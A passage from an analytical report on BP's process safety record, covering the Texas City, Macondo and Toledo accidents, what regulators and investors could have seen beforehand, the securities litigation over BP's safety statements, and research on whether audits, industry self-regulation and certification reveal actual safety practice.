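BP's internal investigation, published in September 2010, focused on equipment and events on the rig. It acknowledged that the foamed cement design was complex and that better management of change could have made staff more aware of the difficulties. But it did not examine in depth why BP's system had allowed the work to go ahead without a management of change review. *Lessons Learned* called the investigation's scope "extremely narrow" and quoted engineering professor Najmedin Meshkati, who criticized it for leaving out fatigue, long shifts and BP's safety culture.

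The National Commission put much more weight on management. The *Chief Counsel's Report* traced all the technical failures to management errors by BP, Transocean and the cementing company Halliburton, and concluded that better management would "almost certainly" have prevented the blowout. The commission also placed Macondo in a series of BP accidents that included Grangemouth, Texas City and a 2006 pipeline leak at Prudhoe Bay in Alaska, and concluded that BP lacked "consistent and reliable risk-management processes". It noted that BP's recent safety record in Gulf drilling had reportedly been excellent, though for the reasons given earlier, a few good years are weak evidence about the risk of a blowout.

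The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council's *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012) reached a similar conclusion about management, attributing the flawed decisions to a weak safety culture and a deficient approach to safety as a system. Its committee was more cautious about the physical evidence, noting that the laboratory tests that had cast doubt on the foamed cement's stability did not reproduce the conditions in the well.

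In September 2014 Carl Barbier, a federal judge in New Orleans, found BP grossly negligent and assigned it 67 percent of the fault, Transocean 30 percent and Halliburton 3 percent. He relied heavily on how particular people had handled the well. For example, a well site leader and an engineer on shore discussed the odd pressure readings by telephone on the evening of April 20 but did not have the test repeated. Barbier ruled out punitive damages under the regional appeals court's precedent, which allows them against a company only if the misconduct came from corporate policy or involved a policymaking official.

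The judge was applying a legal test for when to punish a company, so the ruling did not clear BP's management system, though people sometimes read it that way. An investigator can conclude that a weak system made bad decisions more likely even if no executive ordered or approved them. The CSB's evidence about the risk register, the contract and the bridging document supports that conclusion, but it does not show that full use of OMS would have stopped the men on the rig from misreading the test.

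### Did the reforms hold at the refineries?

BP's refineries are a fairer test of whether OMS worked where BP introduced it, because it had more time and attention there. In October 2009, six months before the blowout, OSHA proposed $87.4 million in penalties against BP over Texas City, the largest in the agency's history at the time. OSHA listed 270 cases in which BP had not corrected hazards as it had agreed to after the explosion, and 439 new willful violations, many involving pressure relief systems. BP contested the findings. In August 2010 it agreed to pay $50.6 million over the uncorrected hazards.

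In the same year, the independent monitor had reported that the refineries were meeting nearly all their milestones. Both accounts could be right, because the monitor measured progress against BP's plans, while OSHA looked for specific hazards that BP had promised to remove. The OSHA findings do not rule out improvement, but they show that a refinery could be on schedule with a reform program while regulators still found hundreds of serious faults.

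A fire on September 20, 2022, at the refinery BP operated near Toledo, Ohio, raised the question of whether BP had learned the most basic lesson of Texas City. As at Texas City, a tower had overflowed and flammable liquid had formed a vapor cloud. The fire killed two employees, the brothers Ben and Max Morrissey. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2024) put the property damage at about $597 million.

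The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024) explains how it happened. A leak forced staff to shut down a unit that normally received naphtha, a light petroleum liquid, and to bypass another. Naphtha then built up in an upstream vessel. Operators opened a valve to the bypassed unit to lower the level, but the bypass line was open, and naphtha overflowed through it into a drum that supplied fuel gas to the refinery's furnaces. The drum's closed drains could not remove the liquid fast enough. The brothers released it onto the ground, possibly believing it was a mostly harmless solution of water and amine, a treatment chemical. The control room had received more than 3,700 alarms in the previous 12 hours.

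Staff had seen almost the same overflow in 2019. They investigated it by asking "why" five times, a method that tends to lead to a single cause, and acted only to stop another piece of equipment from plugging. They recommended nothing to keep naphtha out of the drum. The refinery had also identified an automatic shutoff for high liquid levels in the tower but had not installed it.

The Toledo overflow resembled Texas City only in part. One of the Toledo drum's level instruments worked correctly, and operators responded to its high-level alarm. The CSB also found that the industry lacked good guidance on preventing such overflows, and BP alone could not be blamed for that. But other companies had acted without such guidance. After Texas City, ExxonMobil developed its own method for assessing the danger of overfilling, applied it to about 500 vessels and found that 30 percent needed further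 protection.

BP had closed every recommendation the CSB made to it after Texas City. One called for control screens that compare the flow into and out of a tower and for automatic controls against overfilling, but the CSB had addressed it to the Texas City refinery, not to Toledo. The Baker Panel's recommendations did cover Toledo, where the panel had found a weak safety culture and advised BP to survey the workforce periodically. After the fire, BP told investigators it knew of no process safety culture assessment at Toledo since the panel's, 15 years earlier.

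## What outsiders could have seen before each accident

Most of the evidence that makes BP's failures look obvious now came out after the accidents. Before the Texas City explosion on March 23, 2005, outsiders could not read the Telos survey, the 2002 study of the refinery's condition or the computer records of earlier startups. Before the Deepwater Horizon explosion on April 20, 2010, they could not read the Macondo risk register or BP's bridging document with Transocean. They did have a public record of deaths, fines, accident reports and company statements. Much of it showed only that BP's work was dangerous, but a smaller part showed that BP's staff had not done what BP promised or the law required.

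### The record on March 22, 2005

| Evidence | Who was best placed to see it | What it showed |
|---|---|---|
| BP's worst-case accident filing | Neighbors and local officials | A hazard |
| Deaths at the refinery, including three in 2004 | Workers, neighbors and journalists | A hazard |
| OSHA citations over 20 years | Regulators and journalists | Gaps between law and practice, mostly isolated |
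| The British report on Grangemouth, published in 2003 | Investors and regulators | A gap, but at another site |
| BP's purchase of older refineries through mergers | Investors | A hazard |
| Faulty instruments and skipped procedures | Workers and contractors | A gap |

Neighbors could have known without inside information that the Texas City refinery was dangerous. In a filing with the Environmental Protection Agency dated March 1, 2005, BP described its worst case as a release of hydrogen fluoride, a toxic chemical, that could cause serious harm up to 25 miles away. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board noted that 550,000 people lived within that range. The filing did not show how well BP controlled the risk, and it concerned a different danger from the one that killed 15 people three weeks later.

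OSHA's records listed at least 10 deaths at the refinery in the 20 years before the explosion, and BP's internal documents listed 11. The deaths were a good reason to worry, but they did not show that anyone had broken a rule.

The citations were better evidence of a gap. Over the same 20 years, OSHA cited the refinery for three willful and 82 serious violations. It proposed $270,255 in penalties and collected $77,860, or less than $4,000 a year. The $77,860 was about half of what managers expected to save in 2002 by choosing a smaller flare pipe. These totals exclude the September 2004 accident because OSHA did not settle that case with BP until after the explosion. But a journalist who looked up the fines in early 2005 would have found little to suggest that the refinery was exceptional.

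In 1992, OSHA cited a blowdown drum and stack at the Texas City refinery, then owned by Amoco, as unsafe. The equipment was similar to that involved in the 2005 explosion. According to the CSB, OSHA withdrew the citation in a settlement, and the refinery did not connect the drum to a flare.

Investors could read the British regulators' finding that Grangemouth had not consistently met BP's own group policies. This was the clearest public evidence of a paper safety system at BP, though it concerned a complex in Scotland. Investors also knew that BP had gone from one North American refinery in 1998 to five by 2000, four of them acquired through mergers. The process safety expert Jack Philley warned in 2002 that a company that takes over an older, riskier plant may carry more risk until it pays for improvements. Investors could not tell whether BP was making such improvements.

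Workers and contractors knew the most. They could see the dirty sight glass, the broken alarms and the trailers beside the unit. Few could see how these problems combined, and their main route to an outside authority was a complaint to OSHA. Inspections that followed complaints were usually short and limited to the alleged violations.

### Why federal inspectors missed the gap

OSHA had understood for years that injury rates were a poor way to choose which plants to inspect. After 40 special inspections of chemical plants in 1985 and 1986, it concluded that inspectors had to examine management systems as well as equipment to prevent catastrophes. In 1990, after the explosion at the Phillips chemical plant, it reported to the president that, by the usual measures, the petrochemical industry had fewer accidents than manufacturing as a whole. It promised to consider the risk of catastrophe when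 setting its priorities.

Two years later, OSHA adopted a suitable method, called a Program Quality Verification inspection. Inspectors first check that a company has the required process safety program, then judge whether it meets the federal standard. Finally, they interview staff, sample records and inspect the plant to find out whether people follow the program. This last step could have exposed rules people ignored and forms they signed without doing the work.

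Federal OSHA rarely used the method. Each of its 10 regions was supposed to nominate five plants a year, from more than 2,800 facilities in the targeted industries. Between 1995 and March 2005, the agency carried out nine planned inspections of this kind, none of them at a refinery. OSHA had written in its instructions that such an inspection might take weeks or months, but five of the nine lasted less than a month. State agencies, which enforce workplace safety in some states, carried out 48, including six at refineries.

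OSHA made one planned process safety inspection at Texas City, in 1998, but it was part of a local program, not one of these comprehensive inspections. OSHA planned none in 2004, when three workers died there.

OSHA had few people who could inspect process safety. An official in its Houston South office told the CSB that the country's only fully trained and experienced process safety team was based there and had three or four inspectors. The office is near Texas City, so distance does not explain OSHA's neglect of the site. The official's account is hard to check because OSHA did not provide the national staffing and training records that the board requested. It is consistent with the National Transportation Safety Board's 2002 finding that Michigan had two process safety inspectors for 2,800 facilities with catastrophic chemical risks.

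The federal standard required companies to review changes to equipment, chemicals and procedures, but not mergers, staff reductions or budget cuts. So an inspector could have cited Texas City for an outdated procedure, but not for failing to consider how losing most of its trainers would affect safety.

A comprehensive inspection might still have missed the danger of overfilling the tower, as BP's own auditors did twice, but it would probably have found many other problems. OSHA identified more than 300 violations when it inspected the refinery after the explosion, compared with 85 in the previous 20 years. Inspectors look harder after an accident that kills 15 people, and the refinery may have deteriorated, but neither seems enough to explain such a large difference.

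### The record on April 19, 2010

Five years later, outsiders knew far more about BP.

| Evidence | What it showed |
|---|---|
| Baker Panel and CSB reports, 2007 | Gaps at BP's US refineries |
| Prudhoe Bay leak in 2006 and guilty plea in 2007 | A gap in pipeline maintenance |
| OSHA's proposed penalties, October 2009 | A gap between promised and completed repairs |
| Earlier blowouts on rigs working for BP | A hazard |
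| BP's falling injury rate | Nothing reliable about major accidents |
| BP's reports on the rollout of OMS | An unfinished reform, with no sign of which wells it covered |

The Prudhoe Bay leak was important because it happened outside refining. In early 2006 a corroded pipeline at BP's oil field in northern Alaska leaked unnoticed for weeks, according to investors who later sued the company. A second spill followed. BP pleaded guilty to criminal negligence and paid a fine that the investors put at $22 million.

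Congress held hearings on the pipeline leaks. *Ninth Circuit Sends Warning on 10(b)(5) Consequences of Corporate Environmental Communication*, the law firm Crowell & Moring's account of a separate shareholder case about the pipelines, noted that testimony from regulators and maintenance executives compared unfavorably with BP's public statements. In 2007 and 2011, BP also made admissions about its pipeline practices that differed from what it had told shareholders. Only the 2007 admissions were available before Macondo.

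Anyone following the hearings could have compared BP's assurances with published findings. In May 2007 Robert Malone, the head of BP America, told a House committee that "budget guidelines should never result in a compromise in safety performance", and that this had long been the company's philosophy. Two months earlier the CSB had concluded that cost-cutting had impaired process safety at Texas City.

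The OSHA penalties of October 2009 were even stronger evidence. They came after BP had accepted the Baker Panel's recommendations and introduced OMS, and OSHA based them on comparing BP's promises with its equipment. In September 2009, four years after the explosion, OSHA had warned that BP still had not finished identifying which alarms were critical to process safety. An outsider had good reason to doubt BP's reports of progress, at least at Texas City. But these findings concerned a refinery and were not direct evidence of how BP designed wells.

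The public evidence about BP's wells mostly showed hazards. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas recounted in *In re BP p.l.c. Securities Litigation* that the investors listed two blowouts on the rig Ocean King in 2002, one on another contracted rig in the Gulf in 2003 and one in the Nile delta in 2004. After the Ocean King blowouts, the offshore regulator warned every company drilling in the Gulf about failed cement jobs. The warning described an industry-wide danger, since cement had failed for other companies too.

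More specific information came out too late. The investors alleged that BP told US officials after a September 2008 blowout in Azerbaijan that it suspected bad cement in numerous wells, but did not mention the accident in its annual report. They also alleged that BP had agreed to let Transocean remove one of the Deepwater Horizon's two blind shear rams, the blades that cut the drillpipe and seal a well in an emergency. *The New York Times* reported on internal worries about the rig's safety on May 28, 2010, more than five weeks after the Deepwater Horizon blowout.

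### What the offshore regulator could see

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the Interior Department, regulated offshore drilling. Like OSHA, it had too few inspectors. It also had a conflict of interest because, as the National Commission found, it both oversaw safety and collected the government's revenue from offshore oil and gas. Its rules were weaker than OSHA's. Almost 20 years after first proposing the idea, MMS still did not require every operator to have a plan for managing safety risks, so its inspectors had no equivalent of the requirement under which OSHA could have cited a refinery for not following its own safety program.

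MMS inspectors concentrated on equipment and compliance with specific rules. They visited the Deepwater Horizon on April 1, 2010, and recorded no violations. They could not have found the flaws in BP's plan for plugging the well on that visit, because BP's engineers did not write the first version until April 12.

MMS did have a chance to question part of that plan on April 16, when BP asked for permission to set the upper cement plug unusually deep. The agency agreed in less than 90 minutes. Its rules did not require the negative pressure test that the crew later misread, so its staff had no standard for judging BP's test instructions.

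MMS already held BP's plan for responding to an oil spill in the Gulf. The plan named a wildlife expert who had died years earlier and listed walruses among the animals at risk, although none live in the Gulf. It also claimed a capacity to recover oil that BP turned out not to have. MMS staff could have noticed the first two errors by reading the plan carefully. Gulf Coast residents and most investors were less likely to see the plan, which received little publicity before the spill.

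### What BP told its shareholders

BP published its annual report for 2009 about two months before the blowout. In the opening letters, the chairman, Carl-Henric Svanberg, wrote that BP worked "at the frontiers of the energy industry" and that the board would remain vigilant about risk. The chief executive, Tony Hayward, wrote that the recordable injury rate had fallen by 20 percent in a year, to 0.34, and that reported major incidents in refining had fallen by 90 percent since 2005. He also wrote that 47 of the 54 sites in exploration and production had moved to OMS.

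The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that the report contained only three indicators that BP described as concerning safety: the injury rate, oil spills and greenhouse gas emissions. None was a leading indicator. Shareholders could not tell how many major incidents the 90 percent reduction was based on, what target BP had set or how other companies had done. Yet the refining section compared BP's financial results with industry benchmarks.

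Hayward's totals may have been correct, but shareholders had no way to connect them to a particular refinery or well. The same was true of BP's earlier claim, in its annual report for 2007, that it had completed 50 major accident risk assessments. A reader would not have guessed that the assessments left out contractors' rigs.

An outsider who had read the Baker Panel's report could have spotted one warning sign. In February 2008, a year after the panel explained why injury rates are a poor measure of process safety, Hayward told investors on a call that the injury rate was "the standard measure of safety in our industry". He also mentioned that oil spills and equipment integrity incidents had fallen.

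The CSB concluded that the boards of BP and Transocean had met the requirements for disclosing material safety information, but had not given shareholders enough data to judge process safety. It suggested that figures for overdue inspections, kicks and the time crews took to respond to kicks would have been more useful. BP's internal reports for the Gulf lacked such figures, so if a rule had required BP to publish them, outsiders would have learned that the data were missing before they learned anything about the condition of the wells.

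Large investors could also question BP in person. *South Yorkshire Pensions Authority v. BP p.l.c. et al* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas, 2014) describes four meetings between BP and the advisers of one pension investor from February 2007 to March 2010. Peter Sutherland, then BP's chairman, spoke at the first two, and the Baker Panel's work was a main topic of the first. Investors could press for detail at such meetings, but they still had to rely on BP's description of its own reforms.

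### The lawsuit over BP's safety statements

Investors who bought BP shares before the blowout sued the company for fraud. Their complaint listed dozens of statements from 2007 to 2010. Under US securities law, investors must identify a specific statement that was false or misleading and important to their decision, and show that the speaker meant to deceive or was severely reckless. Vague optimism does not qualify, because courts assume that reasonable investors do not rely on it.

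Judge Keith Ellison ruled twice on whether the case could proceed. At that stage a judge generally accepts the investors' factual allegations as true, so these rulings did not decide whether BP had committed fraud. In his first rulings, in February 2012, he let claims proceed about BP's progress on the Baker Panel's recommendations and its ability to respond to a spill. According to The D&O Diary, a legal blog, he thought the alleged facts supported the claim that BP had "seriously overstated" its progress on the recommendations. He also thought they showed that BP was knowingly retaliating against workers who raised safety concerns while publicly denying it.

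A year later, Ellison (2013), in *In re BP P.L.C. Securities Litigation*, considered 16 statements about OMS and let seven go forward. Some examples show where he drew the line:

| Date | What BP or its executives said | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| September 2007 | OMS would be "a blueprint for safety" throughout BP | Too general to mislead |
| February 2008 | BP had begun to introduce OMS "across all of BP's operations" | Too general to mislead |
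| February 2009 | OMS governed "how every BP project, site, operation and facility is managed" | Possibly misleading |
| March 2009 | The Gulf of Mexico had completed the transition in 2008 | Possibly misleading |
| March 2010 | OMS was "a single operating framework for all BP operations" | Possibly misleading |
| April 2010 | OMS was "a single framework for all BP operations to follow" | Dismissed for lack of evidence of intent |

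The dispute was mainly about rigs that BP rented. The investors alleged that contractors' rigs drilled six of the seven wells BP was working on in the Gulf in 2010. BP argued that OMS covered these rigs because BP compared each contractor's safety system with its own standards and used bridging documents to correct any shortcomings. Ellison accepted that BP's internal documents described such a process. But he thought investors could reasonably have understood "single" and "every" to mean that BP's own system would apply everywhere, when many sites would use a contractor's system that BP had judged to be equivalent.

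BP's lawyer conceded that the March 2009 statement about the Gulf was untrue, because some operations there had not moved to OMS by the end of 2008. BP said it had made an honest mistake because "site" could mean a whole regional business within the company, and the management level of the Gulf business had moved. A careful reader might have noticed the discrepancy at the time, since eight days earlier BP had published a sentence that could be read as saying that only "the majority" of its Gulf operations had completed the move.

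The rulings do not reliably show which statements were accurate. The statements of March and April 2010 were almost identical, but the claim over the March statement survived because Hayward had signed the report containing it. The claim over the April statement failed because the investors could not tie it to an executive who knew it was misleading. The judge saw "serious flaws" in the evidence that Hayward had intended to mislead anyone, since his public words often matched BP's internal reports. Executives may have believed their descriptions of OMS, which would help BP's legal defense, but outsiders who relied on those descriptions could still have been misled.

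The case never produced a verdict on the OMS statements for investors as a group. In *In re BP p.l.c. Securities Litigation* (2014), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas refused to let investors who had bought shares before the explosion sue as a class, because of how they measured their losses. Their expert proposed damages of up to $18.53 a share, based on how far the price fell after the blowout rather than how much BP's statements had inflated it beforehand, which everyone agreed was a smaller amount. The court did certify a class of investors who had bought shares during the spill, when BP was understating the spill's size. The Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse lists the case as settled, with final judgment in February 2017.

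### Would the same signals have flagged other companies?

Hindsight makes it easy to pick out the warnings that came true. A warning sign is useful only if it appears more often at companies heading for disaster than at others. Suppose that 5 of 100 oil companies will have a disaster, and that a warning sign appears at 4 of those 5 but also at 38 of the other 95. Fewer than one in ten of the 42 companies with the sign will have a disaster. If the sign appears at only 5 of the other 95, the share rises to 4 in 9. These numbers are invented, but they show why other companies' records matter.

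Several of the signals did little to distinguish BP from other companies. A 2002 survey cited by the CSB found that only 44 percent of chemical processing companies covered organizational change in their management of change programs, so BP's poor handling of its mergers was not unusual. Blowouts and cement failures had happened across the industry. The National Commission reported that the spill plans of ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell were almost identical to BP's absurd one, and three of the four also mentioned walruses. Those companies did not have an accident like Macondo, though their plans might have failed just as badly if they had.

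Sparse reporting would not have set BP apart from its peers, either. The CSB noted that they did not publish leading indicators. In its report for 2009, Transocean disclosed its best injury rate ever and the deaths of four employees, but no measure of process safety. Ceres, a nonprofit that works with investors on environmental risks, later compared disclosures in the 2010 annual reports of the ten largest publicly owned oil and gas companies. It rated BP "good" in four of five categories concerning deepwater drilling and "fair" on spill response. No company earned "excellent". By then, the blowout had led BP and several others to disclose more.

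OSHA's fines do set BP apart. The agency's penalties against the company in 2005 and 2009 were each the largest in its history when it announced them. Even this comparison needs care, because OSHA found the violations by inspecting Texas City intensively after a disaster. Federal inspectors had made no planned comprehensive inspection of any refinery in the preceding decade, and a clean record at an uninspected plant is weak evidence that it is safe.

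The hindsight objection is therefore strong for March 2005. The public record justified a thorough inspection of Texas City, as it did for many refineries, but almost nothing in it pointed to an imminent explosion. The objection is weaker for April 2010. By then, investigators had documented gaps in BP's refining and pipeline businesses, and OSHA had found that the company had not fixed hazards it had agreed to correct. Outsiders still could not have predicted a blowout at Macondo, especially since BP's recent safety record in Gulf drilling looked good, but they had enough evidence to stop taking BP's word for its reforms and to ask whether OMS applied to the rigs it rented.

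## How well outside checks reveal whether a safety system is followed

Investors who asked BP whether OMS covered its rented rigs would have received another description written by BP. An outsider needed access to plants, records and workers to learn what staff actually did. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, or Baker Panel, had this access in 2006. It wanted to know whether the refineries followed their safety systems or merely had "paper systems". Most outside checks are cheaper and reveal less. Researchers have tested a few of them on hundreds or thousands of plants, with mixed results.

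### How the Baker Panel looked behind the documents

The Baker Panel hired two process safety firms to examine BP's refineries. Teams of five or six people spent two weeks at each of four refineries between February and June 2006. They compared each refinery's program with federal rules, BP's own standards and some industry guidance, and sampled records and equipment to see what happened in practice. They moved on once they had found a weakness, so they never compiled a full list of faults. At Texas City, BP asked the panel to rely on an audit already required by BP's settlement with OSHA. The panel agreed, on condition that the auditor had full access and that the panel's consultants could observe the audit and do further work.

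The consultants found one imminent hazard, at the refinery in Whiting, Indiana. A distillation tower there had rupture disks beneath its relief valves, thin plates that burst when the pressure gets too high. Pressure trapped between a disk and its valve pushes back on the disk, so the disk bursts later than it should. The consultants found trapped pressure at several valves, then read the operators' quarterly logs for the previous two years. Every log showed too much pressure at seven of the eight valves. The operators had recorded the pressure honestly, but the fault had remained. An auditor who checked only that the logs were complete would have passed them. BP corrected the problem quickly after the consultants reported it.

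Interviews could explain what was in the records. The panel and its staff spoke to more than 700 people, including 324 hourly BP employees, 36 contractors and 349 refinery managers, supervisors and professionals. No BP lawyer or union official attended the interviews with hourly workers, and the panel promised not to tell BP what they said. The panel's staff chose the employees from lists drawn up by BP and the union, or by BP alone at Cherry Point, which had no union. BP could therefore have left people off, though the panel thought the workers it met were candid. Senior managers gave the panel information it could not get from documents, such as the refining vice president's acknowledgment that BP had underinvested in some refineries.

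A few dozen interviews at each site could not show how widespread an opinion was, so the panel also ran an anonymous survey of 65 statements about process safety. Of 10,298 employees and contractors, 7,451 (72 percent) took part, with rates ranging from 65 percent at Whiting to 76 percent at Texas City. Some statements were favorable and others unfavorable, so a worker who agreed with everything would not have made the refinery look safe. The panel reported no results for groups of fewer than 15 people. The large number of responses let it compare refineries and jobs, which is how it found that operators at Texas City and Cherry Point differed greatly in their fear of blame. It judged that a statement deserved attention once about 20 percent of the answers were negative, a stricter standard than employers usually apply to staff surveys.

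The survey measured what people believed, and some of them had no direct knowledge of the subject. The panel had no earlier results from BP and none from other companies, so it could not tell whether opinions were improving or whether BP's were unusual. It published the questionnaire, which other companies could have used to produce results for comparison. *The impact of the BP baker report* (Rodríguez, Payne and colleagues, 2011) describes a separate survey about the panel's report, sent in February 2009 to 5,106 subscribers to a process safety mailing list. Only 384 responded, and they indicated that few organizations had used the questionnaire. They were probably more interested in the subject than most, so use across the industry may have been even rarer.

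The panel also reviewed more than 340,000 pages of documents, about half of them from Texas City. The documents let it follow problems through successive audits, in which the same findings recurred, especially late inspections and tests of equipment. The panel also learned from missing records. BP generally could not say how many people worked on process safety or how much it spent on it, because it did not track either figure separately.

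BP appointed and paid for the panel, which would normally be a reason for suspicion, but the severity of the findings suggests that this mattered little here. A greater obstacle to copying the method is that the panel worked after the explosion, when BP had strong reasons to cooperate. A company without a recent disaster could refuse most of what a similar panel asked for, and its workers might be less willing to talk.

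### What a paper audit finds

The Baker Panel criticized the qualifications of BP's own auditors, the scope of their work and BP's reliance on insiders. Its main worry was that the auditors checked whether legally required management systems existed, while BP did not appear to use the audits to find out whether those systems produced the intended safety performance.

That criticism applies to many process safety audits, but not to everything BP's auditors did. The GHSER auditors found the gap at Texas City in 2003, but the refinery's leaders postponed much of the response. An audit can therefore fail because the auditor looks only at paper or because nobody with authority acts on the findings, and a better auditor solves only the first problem.

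### A sociological explanation

Sociologists described this kind of gap between formal rules and actual practice long before Texas City. In 1977 John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organizations often adopt rules and departments because regulators, investors and the public expect them, whether or not they help with the work. Because applying all of these rules strictly would disrupt the work, organizations let practice depart from the rules, avoid close inspection and assume that everyone is acting in good faith. Michael Power extended the argument to auditing in his 1997 book *The Audit Society*. Auditors cannot watch everything an organization does, so they examine its system for controlling itself, and the organization learns to produce evidence that the system exists.

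This account predicts that the gap between the written system and actual practice will be widest where outsiders reward a company for having a system but cannot see the work. It also predicts that demands for more paperwork will mostly produce documents rather than changes in practice. This can happen without anyone lying. The Baker Panel wrote that it had seen nothing to suggest that anyone at BP, from directors to hourly workers, had acted other than in good faith. Texas City managers who cited the "operating envelope" program in their assurance reports may well have believed it was working.

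The theory fits other parts of the record less well. Operators departed from the startup procedure because the tower's level swung too sharply for them to follow the procedure comfortably, which is an engineering problem. BP's personal safety rules also governed much of what people did, even though they were just as formal as the process safety standard and outsiders expected them just as much. Unlike with process safety, BP measured the results and paid managers for them. Written rules can therefore affect what people do, and a useful test of the theory has to compare companies under different kinds of supervision.

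### Long inspections and published findings

In Britain, inspectors from several disciplines have spent 80 to 150 days a year at each refinery. The Baker Panel's consultants reviewed each of their sites once, spending 50 to 60 working days there, counting each person's days separately. OSHA's comprehensive inspections were far rarer, as described above. The operator of a major British site must also explain in writing which major accidents could happen there and how it prevents them, so inspectors can compare that account with the plant. Because inspectors return every year, they can see whether the company made last year's repairs.

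Even this much attention does not guarantee safety. The British regulator supervised the Grangemouth complex before its accidents in 2000 but published its criticism of BP's management only afterward.

Norway's offshore safety regulator publishes its audit reports, which name the company and list the breaches, so an investor or a union can see whether the same fault recurs. The regulator also publishes a yearly review of risk across the industry. This covers gas leaks, kicks and tests of safety equipment, and every second year it includes a survey of offshore workers. By contrast, BP's managers in the Gulf of Mexico had no count of kicks in their monthly figures.

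Publishing a regulator's findings can become a formality if the regulator does not check whether companies have corrected the faults it found. In 2019 Norway's auditor general criticized the country's regulator for failing to check this in several cases. A reader of the published reports could have seen a finding and the company's promise to deal with it without knowing whether the company had kept that promise.

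### Public indicators and protected reports

Another approach is to make companies publish safety figures. The Baker Panel recommended that BP work with the CSB, unions and industry on a common set of process safety indicators. The American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, issued a standard with four tiers of indicators in April 2010, the month of the Macondo blowout. The first two tiers count leaks and other releases, divided by severity. The third counts events that test the safeguards, such as a relief valve opening, and the fourth measures how well the site does its safety work, such as whether it finishes inspections on time.

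The standard asks companies to report the first two tiers publicly and leaves the others mainly for internal use. Outsiders therefore see the lagging indicators but usually not the figures that would show whether staff follow the safety system. Counts of leaks are still much better than injury rates, for the reasons given earlier, and a common definition lets outsiders compare companies.

Workers often know about a gap years before anyone else, but they need a safe way to report it. In 2005, BP's confidential telephone line received two process safety concerns from refineries. A year later, 360 hourly workers and contractors at those refineries talked to the panel's staff. Some of the difference is because the panel invited them, but the panel also concluded that BP's system probably led people to underreport incidents and near misses.

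Since 1976, US aviation has dealt with this problem by letting pilots and air traffic controllers report hazards and their own mistakes in confidence to NASA, which neither employs nor licenses them. NASA removes names before it shares the lessons, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. Inspectors can use these reports to decide where to look, but not to estimate how common a problem is, because people choose what to send in.

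### What happened when the chemical industry policed itself

The longest-running test of a written safety code comes from Responsible Care, a program the US chemical industry's trade association created in 1989. Over the previous decade, the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry had fallen by half. Every member had to adopt six codes, one of them on process safety, with more than 100 management practices in all.

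The program was close to what Meyer and Rowan had described. King and Lenox pointed out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the codes required certain activities but no particular results. A company could have met the rule on reducing waste by using less office paper. Each member assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the result. No outsider had to verify it, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

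King and Lenox compared the program's members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, using data on 3,606 facilities. They weighted each plant's emissions by toxicity and adjusted for its size and line of business. Companies that joined tended to be dirtier than comparable ones that did not, and after 1990 members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. When they compared each company with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant, but that method relied on the few companies that joined or left during those years. The cautious conclusion is that the program did not speed up improvement among its members.

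A later study with more years of data, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), found worse results. It examined 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to similar plants outside the program.

The same two economists found the opposite for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69 percent. Their presentation of this research, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, defined an accident as an event with at least one death or three hospitalizations.

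The size of this effect is very uncertain. Companies choose whether to join, so members may differ from non-members in ways that affect safety. To account for this, the researchers used pressure from pollution regulators, which made a company more likely to join but, they assumed, did not otherwise affect accidents at its plants. That assumption may be wrong, because a company that repairs leaks to satisfy a pollution regulator may also prevent fires. When the researchers instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, less than a quarter of the earlier figure.

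A voluntary code may still have helped more with accidents than with pollution. A fatal explosion kills a company's own workers and costs it money, whereas neighbors bear much of the harm from emissions. If so, the code would work best as advice to companies that already had a reason to follow it.

The program helped the industry's reputation. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical company did less harm to the others after the industry set up its self-regulatory body. Every member therefore had a reason to support the program, even those that did little to carry it out.

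### Whether certification helped

Critics of Responsible Care had long said that nobody checked the members. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) describes a test by the Public Interest Research Group, a consumer organization, which called 192 participating facilities in 1992 and asked nine questions about policies that the program required them to make public. Only 58 percent responded, and 17 percent of those answered every question. In 1996 the industry association introduced reviews by industry peers. When the consumer group repeated its test in 1998, only a quarter of the facilities were willing and able to provide the information.

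From 2005 the association required every member to be certified by an independent auditor and recertified every three years. If the lack of outside checks had been the main problem, members should have improved compared with other companies. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no statistically significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities between 1996 and 2010. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible effect on emissions, on average, at 821 plants, although Li and colleagues had cited an early draft of that work in 2014 as evidence of a reduction.

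Because serious accidents are rare, the first of these studies could have missed a modest benefit. Emissions are easier to measure, and certification does not seem to have changed them either. In their 2014 draft, Li and colleagues do cite two studies in which plants certified to ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, improved their environmental performance. But ISO 14001 certification is voluntary, so better-run plants may be more likely to apply.

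King and Lenox contrasted Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which US nuclear companies inspect one another. The institute's inspectors knew the plants well, and a bad report from them could have serious consequences. The institute twice gave its assessment of a plant to the federal regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. This system may be hard to copy because the nuclear industry had few companies and little competition.

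### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Certification may have disappointed because the company being audited usually chooses and pays the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested what happens when the company does neither. They worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India, where highly polluting plants had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions three times a year.

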